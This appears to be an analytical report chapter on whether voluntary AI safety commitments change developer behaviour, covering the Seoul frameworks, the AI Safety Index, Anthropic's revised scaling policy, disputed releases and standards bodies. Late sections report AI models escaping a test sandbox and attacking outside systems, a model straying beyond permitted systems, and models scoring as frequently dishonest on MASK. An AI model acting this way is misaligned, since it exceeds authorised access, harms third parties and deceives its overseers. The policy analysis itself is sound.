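Because the Seoul promise had a deadline, the dates when companies published their frameworks are some evidence of its effect. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, so the Seoul promise cannot have caused either. Google DeepMind published one on 17 May 2024, four days before the UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments, and may have been preparing to sign them.

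Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Of the evidence so far, this looks most like a voluntary promise changing what developers did. But the companies also expected European rules that would require similar documents, and that may be why they published.

xAI had only a draft ready for the summit. The draft applied to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the finished framework in August. Two other signatories did worse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu, had published no framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

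The index's reviewers also found weaknesses in the frameworks that do exist. Companies rarely express their thresholds in numbers, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. xAI's framework does not specify who decides what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that leaves it free to decide later how to respond when a model reaches a threshold.

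The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on what a model can do and how the developer tested it, about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days anyone could use the model in Google's app. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

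The critics were right that such reports are most useful before millions of people start using a model, but Google could defend itself on the wording of its commitments. The White House text requires a report for every significant public release but sets no deadline, and the Seoul text requires "public transparency" without mentioning model cards. General availability came in June, so by Google's own interpretation the report was early. A commitment to publish on the day the public gained access would have left little to dispute.

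### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. It has published four editions of its index since 2024. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then across all six.

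Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 points. The table also shows what the index records about each company and the Seoul promise.

| Company | Score | Grade | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
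| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

(The index's text gives OpenAI a C+, but a score of 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

Whether a company signed at Seoul was a poor predictor of its score. Mistral signed and came last, below both companies that had not signed. xAI signed and published a framework but scored lower than Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The four highest-scoring companies all signed, but the index gives credit for signing and for having a framework, so part of any advantage for signatories comes from the scoring method.

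Changes between editions of the index are more informative, because the institute keeps most indicators the same. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier, so signing cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. Some of xAI's fall may be due to how the index measures companies, since xAI did not answer the survey for the July edition and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

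The index also provides evidence on red-teaming and information sharing. Reviewers praised OpenAI for the breadth of its risk assessment, but OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, which makes those testers less independent. Almost no company had an independent body review its safety evaluations.

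OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared information on threats and dangerous capabilities under an agreement they had signed. It did not say which companies had shared information or what they had shared. The public still cannot tell whether the companies are keeping their promise.

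### Objections to the index

Mistral argues that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. It told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some merit, because one indicator rewards protections that stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a developer can hardly enforce these once anyone can download the model. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models and also score badly. But openness did not prevent Mistral from publishing the framework it had promised at Seoul.

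Axios also pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, who also commented on the Dumfries House Principles, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute organised the statement, so the indicator partly measures agreement with its own campaign. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven disagreed.

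This bias probably affects the grades more than the order of the companies, because a reviewer who thinks nobody should be building such systems yet is likely to mark every developer down. Only four companies appear in both the index and the study by Wang and colleagues. Both rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, and they disagree only about whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first.

That agreement is limited evidence, because both assessments depend heavily on what companies disclose. A careful company that publishes little will score badly on both, and a careless company may score well if its documents are well written. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or always tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it does not try to assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose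 it. Protecting the weights is also the promise for which Wang and colleagues found the least evidence, and neither assessment can establish whether the weights are secure.

A scorecard might still change what companies do. The institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", much as the chemical industry hoped that meetings between executives would embarrass the laggards. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He took answers from more than half of them as a sign that they cared, but he did not name a practice that any company had changed because of the survey. The four companies that did not answer, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all among the five lowest scorers.

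## What happens when a promise becomes costly?

Most of the promises that AI developers have kept were easy to keep. Publishing a safety report takes some staff time, and marking generated images does not delay a product. A pledge to pause is harder to keep because the developer could have to hold back a finished model while competitors sell theirs. By July 2026 the leading American developers had weakened or dropped their pause pledges. But that summer OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

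### What Anthropic first promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI post, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would change over time (Anthropic, 2023).

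The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher numbers for stricter sets. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early company summary, called the "commitment to pause the scaling" of models or delay their release if safeguards were not ready "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Version 2.2 of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

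The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund traced to the first version. That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

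Anthropic also adjusted the safeguards as its models approached the thresholds. According to the revision history in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 so that it no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a standard just before having to meet it.

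### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," and they now include several former duties.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
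|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, subject to the exception | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required at a higher level of danger | Recommended to the industry |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do all the work of a junior remote researcher | A model that could fit two years of past AI progress into one |
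| Proof of safety at that threshold | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Recommended to the industry |

The two remaining duties to delay apply only to models that reach the last of these thresholds. Suppose Anthropic builds such a model and believes its rivals are a year behind. It must hold the model back until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But if a rival catches up after four months, the duty ends, even if the safeguards are no better. Williams and Freund observed that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less, but now begins with weaker ones and tightens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

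Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the explanation depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Version 3.0 also added a requirement to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information.

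Anthropic revised its wording on pausing again in April, adding that it might consider a pause in other situations too. By July it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where neither duty applied. Outsiders can check whether a company has paused, but not how strongly it considered doing so.

The July revision also redefined the research threshold. If AI progress would have slowed to half its normal speed, but AI tools doubled it back to normal, this would not cross the new threshold. Anthropic's reason is that steady progress gives less cause to expect a sudden acceleration.

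Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous. A defender could reply that the Seoul text does not forbid a company to change its thresholds. Either way, Anthropic rewrote its policy despite having made the promise jointly with fifteen other companies, in front of governments.

### The pressure to find nothing

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023, before joining Anthropic, he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He objected to the old policy mainly because it attached a severe penalty to an honest finding.

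The next safeguards on the list would have had to withstand hackers working for states. Karnofsky saw no way to build these quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, yet Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Staff who assessed a new model therefore knew that finding it had crossed a threshold would do the company enormous damage. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but he did not want to keep relying on people to resist it.

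Karnofsky's account is unusually useful evidence because he is an insider describing how a promise could fail without anyone openly breaking it. A company can comply with an if-then rule by never finding that its condition has been met. His account also has limits, since he was defending a change he had spent about a year arguing for.

If, as Karnofsky argued, a company's own staff are under pressure to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold, one solution is to remove the penalty for concluding that it has, as Anthropic did. Another is to have outsiders decide. Karnofsky considered outside review promising but too experimental to rely on yet, as there were no established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could have helped to create them by committing to use them.

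Karnofsky also believed that the old policy had made Anthropic's models much better at resisting attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. This required work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to refuse. He was unsure whether the result had been worth so much effort, which makes his claim more believable than simple praise would be. On security, he feared that the policy had drawn attention to a few impressive measures at the expense of routine ones.

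If he is right, the policy moderated Anthropic's behaviour when the goal was hard but achievable. The company changed the goal when meeting it might have required stopping for years.

### "Blazing ahead"

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the new policy by telling TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.0 of the policy argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models.

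The argument is plainly right that a company that pauses alone will lose business. It is less certain that the world would be more dangerous as a result. That depends on whether the rivals are less careful, whether Anthropic's safety research would suffer much from a pause of a few months, and whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. Anthropic notes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge before it had a model that required it to either pause or break its word.

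Other developers can also cite their rivals as a reason to relax their commitments, and some already had. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its own adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

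Karnofsky and his critics also disagreed about what a pause would communicate. Williams and Freund thought it would be a credible signal, because a company would not give up revenue over a danger it didn't believe in. They doubted that a Risk Report in which the company admitted to high risk would attract the same attention. Karnofsky thought a lone pause would probably make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He expected a long period in which a company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. Anthropic had been in this position since May 2025, when it adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make weapons. Nine months later, after an expensive trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they would.

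### Was the change honest?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, which would leave it behind; keep the pledge and later use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little to the danger; or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third option because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They thought the old policy had given the public false comfort, and that governments could see from the new one that they cannot leave the problem to companies.

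Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust. He said the abandoned commitments included one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and noted that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made them. Karnofsky argued that the people who devised these policies had never seen a voluntary pause as a main goal. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was promising one, and that the company was responsible for this. Anthropic's early summary supports the critics on this point because it singled out the pause.

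Both sides can be right, because being honest about future plans doesn't undo the effects of the earlier promise. For more than two years, Anthropic benefited from a reputation that rested partly on a pledge some of its own people did not think it should keep. It would have been more honest to state the condition about rivals prominently in 2023, as METR had suggested companies do. The revised policy also gives outsiders less to hold the company to. Anthropic sets the goals in its roadmap, assesses its own progress and, in most cases, decides what to leave out of its reports.

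Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. Gallagher quotes their warning that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." They argued that the investors and computing companies that fund frontier models will not tolerate safety rules that reduce their returns, so even a developer founded to promote safety must seek profit or lose the funding it needs to stay at the frontier. They doubted that public pressure would help, and pointed out that Meta had no such policy and had suffered little for it.

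Their prediction was good but not perfect. Anthropic did drop the pledge, but it kept the safeguards it had already built, even though these cost money to run and sometimes annoy customers. Meta published a framework seven months after they wrote, so the pressure they dismissed may have had some effect. There is also no direct evidence that investors demanded that Anthropic drop the pledge.

The July 2026 AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from pausing. Axios concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse. That may have happened in some cases, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend on their rivals' conduct months before Anthropic's rewrite.

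### Three disputed releases

A company can also leave a rule in place and release a model that seems to break it. Gallagher describes three such disputes. She draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter oversight, so her account of the companies' defences should be read with some care.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on a later page that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

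OpenAI said that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher does not mention that OpenAI applied the "High" label as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model deserved it, which is a fair point in OpenAI's favour. But its main defence is weak even on its own reading of the rule, because if OpenAI could not measure how independently the model could act, it could not know that the safeguards were unnecessary.

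Google's case depended on whether it had released a new model or an old one. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Google's safety framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had also carried out further evaluations, and that their results had confirmed the update's safety.

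Seven days after the update, Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, so the public had used it for seven days on the basis of its predecessor's evaluations. Her inference is plausible but unproven. She also compared the new score with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1 per cent without Deep Think. The fairer comparison is with the earlier version of Deep Think, which had scored 45.1 per cent.

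That is still a material increase, so the rule appears to have applied regardless of the underlying model. Google may have complied if it carried out further evaluations before the launch, but it published none with the update, so the public could not check.

The clearest breach was xAI's. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher reports that the company justified the release by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She replied that dishonesty may matter more in such a model, because it acts on a user's computer instead of only answering questions.

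An exception for programming models might have been sensible if xAI had written it down beforehand, but it looks like an excuse because xAI announced it with a model that needed it. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit works only if the figure is the share of dishonest answers. xAI may have trained the model to be more honest, or it may have aimed for a score within the limit. Either way, a model that lies in almost half of these tests is now acceptable under xAI's rule.

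Google and OpenAI could dispute what their rules meant, whereas xAI's rule was precise enough that the company could only argue it didn't apply. But the precise wording did not stop xAI from releasing its model, because nobody outside the company had the power to block it. In all three cases, the company that wanted to sell the model also interpreted the rule.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during a security test and attacked a real company's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

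OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week training pause and tighter security (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outside groups.

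OpenAI stopped again in September after further incidents. The Press Trust of India reported that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model operate other software, such as a web browser. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on.

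These decisions were costly. Fortune (2026) pointed out that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars and risked losing customers to a competitor with a better model. The early pauses had a limited cost, however, because they lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic's halt to outside evaluations also differs from a pause in development, because evaluations are a safety practice. Shelving a model with a planned release date was probably the most expensive decision, though the public evidence for why it was shelved is a press report.

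### Why did they stop?

A prior commitment best explains a decision OpenAI made in August. The company's framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for a model that reaches its highest danger level, "Critical". On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. This is roughly how an if-then rule is supposed to work, and OpenAI acted without waiting for proof. But the attack had taken place less than a month earlier, so the company had a fresh reason to take its rule seriously.

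The incident itself better explains the two-week pause. According to Axios, OpenAI announced new safety rules at the same time, which suggests that the existing ones had not dealt adequately with the problem. The incident also better explains why Anthropic stopped some of its work, since it had dropped its general pause pledge six months earlier and neither of its remaining duties to delay appears to have applied. Anthropic stopped cyber tests and the training most likely to produce similar behaviour, which matches what had gone wrong. A company that only wanted to impress the public might have chosen something more visible.

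Outside pressure is harder to separate from the incidents, because the incidents produced much of it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development. Fortune reported more than 1,100 signatories, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200. Such a letter has more force than most petitions because staff can resign. Faegre Drinker's briefing also mentioned a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. Pausing could reassure employees and show officials that a company did not need to be forced.

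In Fortune's view, the two companies were competing to look more attentive to safety. This resembles what scholars of international institutions call social influence. It also weakens Kaplan's argument, because a company that pauses while its main rival does the same loses less ground than one that pauses alone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, which would reduce the loss further.

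It is less clear why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its framework may have required it, but the reported fault was also the kind that had caused the summer's incidents, and another attack by an OpenAI model would have invited lawsuits and regulation. Customers are also unlikely to want a model that strays beyond its instructions, so holding it back was partly in OpenAI's own interest. Chemical companies in Responsible Care likewise seem to have done more about accidents than about pollution. The summer's events do not show whether a developer would hold back a model over a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment.

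The stoppages also don't refute Karnofsky, who doubted in February that this sort of policy would lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own. Most were short, and most followed an accident. They count slightly more against Hermle and Leicht's argument, because both companies stopped work that would have earned money even though investors were about to value each at around a trillion dollars.

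OpenAI and Anthropic had both interrupted training that summer, so the shutdown mechanisms they promised in the Paris Call in November required little new from them. The declaration does not specify when a company must use the mechanisms, so the company decides.

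## Do standards bodies change developers, or developers the standards?

In the disputes over safety frameworks, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant. A standards body is supposed to prevent any single company from controlling either the writing or the interpretation. But many of the experts who write standards work for companies that will be affected by them, so developers and standards can each influence the other.

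### How a standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, publish the main international standards for AI. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution. A joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has handled AI since 2017.

A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. If enough countries vote for it and at least five promise to send experts, a working group starts drafting. The full subcommittee comments on the draft, and the working group revises it. Each country then has one vote on the revised draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A second ballot follows if the text still needs technical changes.

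Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42. If all 45 participating countries voted and no observers did, twelve objections would block a draft. Abstentions do not count, so if fifteen of those countries abstained, eight objections would be enough. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that members from poorer countries often abstain, while richer countries send much larger delegations.

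The experts who draft ISO standards are usually paid by their employers, or they give their own time, because ISO does not pay them. This favours organisations that can spare staff for years. Roberts and Ziosi say drafting usually takes 18, 24 or 36 months, and one interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

ISO does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires an audit firm, which examines its documents, interviews staff and lists anything the company must correct. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. A national accreditation body supervises the audit firms, but the company being audited chooses and pays the firm.

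Three other bodies do related work under different rules. The European Commission has asked JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidance such as the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and houses the government centre that tests frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, publishes reports on safety practice.

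| Body | Who writes the text | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts sent mainly by national standards bodies | Countries, one vote each | Voluntary, though laws and contracts can refer to it |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts sent mainly by European national bodies | Countries, with votes weighted by size | Voluntary, but following it can serve as evidence of compliance with the AI Act |
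| NIST | Government staff, after public comment | NIST | Voluntary guidance |
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff of the Forum and its member companies | The Forum | Voluntary guidance |

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Companies advertise ISO/IEC 42001 more often than any other AI standard. SC 42 completed it in December 2023. Like ISO 14001, it sets requirements for a management system. A certified company must adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, and assess both the risks of its AI and the effects on individuals and society. It must also audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct failures.

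An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping and telling users what a system can do. The company compares its own measures with this list and must justify any control it leaves out.

The standard leaves the most contested decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable, to the company. It prescribes no test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and no level of danger at which a company must stop. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Two developers could both pass, one after refusing to release a dangerous model and the other after recording the danger, accepting it and releasing the model.

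Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and presented it as building on existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy was sixteen months old, so certification cannot have led to it. Thirteen months later Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge, and nothing in the standard required the company to keep it.

There seems to be no published evidence that certification changed how Anthropic or any other frontier developer tests, protects or releases its models. According to Roberts and Ziosi, no public dataset records which companies have adopted which AI standards. Auditors' lists of corrections would be the most useful evidence, since they would show what a company had to change to pass, but they are normally confidential. Certification may have improved record-keeping or given a safety team more authority without outsiders noticing. But audits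 of management systems in the chemical industry had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents, which is a reason for doubt.

Certification is also an awkward fit for AI models. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that developers change their models so often that a model's certificate could lose its value soon after it was issued. Certifying the organisation avoids this problem but provides little information about any particular model.

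### Two accounts of committee work

On the first account, standards bodies change developers by changing the people who sit on their committees. The political scientist Peter Haas described how an epistemic community, a group of specialists who share a body of knowledge, can persuade governments to adopt a common view of a problem. Similarly, an engineer who has spent two years defending a testing method to critics may come to believe in it and argue for it at work. This resembles Checkel's normative suasion and the learning that Wickham described among Egyptian Islamists. It affects a company only if the engineer has some influence over how the company builds and releases models.

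The second account follows the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies with the most staff write most of the drafts, and they have no reason to propose a requirement they would fail. They can advertise compliance with a rule that requires only what they already do, while smaller rivals pay to meet it.

If standards committees change their members' conduct, that conduct should improve even where no customer or regulator asks for the standard. If companies instead shape the standards, drafts should become vaguer wherever a precise requirement would be expensive for the best-staffed participants.

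Roberts and Ziosi found more support for the view that developers change the standards, though their evidence concerns influence over the process rather than the origin of particular clauses. They interviewed 50 people, including standards writers, users of standards, and members of rival organisations. Several said that certain large technology companies had significant influence. One contrasted well-paid company specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Multinationals can also place employees on several countries' committees, so one company can help shape several national votes.

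Interviewees described several other advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, as largely absent from the formal standards bodies. A phone maker has to take an interest in wireless standards because a phone that doesn't meet them won't connect to the network, but an AI developer that ignores a safety standard can still sell a working model. Because OpenAI mostly stayed away, it could hardly learn new norms from these bodies, and it was not capturing them either.

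A standard that suits the companies that wrote it can still change how other companies behave. Suppose three developers spend eight weeks, five weeks and one week testing each model, and the first two dominate the committee that sets the standard. They agree on a minimum of five weeks. Neither has to do anything new, and the first could cut its testing by three weeks and cite the standard. But the third must add four weeks. Whether this is good depends on whether five weeks is long enough to find the dangers, and whether the third developer was careless or just had a simpler model to test.

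### Who sits on JTC 21?

In *Bias Baked In* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, sorted 143 members of the European committee, JTC 21, by affiliation. It found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent came from civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate members came from US companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon.

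The count is good evidence of who has access to the drafts but weaker evidence of who controls them, because one member may write half a standard while another never attends. Counting consultancies with companies also assumes that consultants favour industry, although some advise governments or specialise in auditing. Some corporate members work for European firms that will buy AI from American firms and may want stricter rules for their suppliers.

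Countries cast the formal votes on standards. A 2022 EU law lets only national standards bodies make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests, partly to limit the influence of foreign companies. Those companies can still have influence, because each national body consults its own committee before taking a position, and they may be well represented there. When voting on a long technical text, most delegates also start from a draft that someone else had time to write.

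A better test of capture would compare successive drafts. If JTC 21 removed a demanding requirement after a company objected, and the final wording matched that company's existing practice, that would be much stronger evidence than membership figures. But companies sometimes object for good technical reasons, so a researcher would also need to know what the committee thought of the objection.

### The cost of waiting for agreement

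The Commission asked for the European standards in May 2023, and JTC 21 missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowing publication without a separate final vote if the earlier ballot succeeded. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, giving the missing standards as one reason, and the EU's legislators agreed to a postponement in 2026.

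These standards mainly concern AI in sensitive uses, such as recruitment and access to public services. A separate part of the Act, supported by the EU Code of Practice, sets the duties of companies that train general-purpose models. So the delay eased pressure on frontier developers mostly where their models were used in high-risk products, and had little bearing on tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks.

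Long negotiations also make it harder to protect a standard from capture. Roberts and Ziosi heard that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed. There are faster procedures, such as letting an outside organisation write a specification and submit it to ISO for approval. But the text then receives less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own document accepted.

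Technical committees are also poorly suited to some subjects, such as fairness. Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness standards for large language models. One interviewee pointed to a US guideline called the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as possible evidence of discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is exactly 80 per cent, so the rule does not count it as evidence of discrimination. The interviewee said that deploying a system built to this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. Engineers cannot settle this disagreement by measuring more carefully, because the two countries have chosen different rules.

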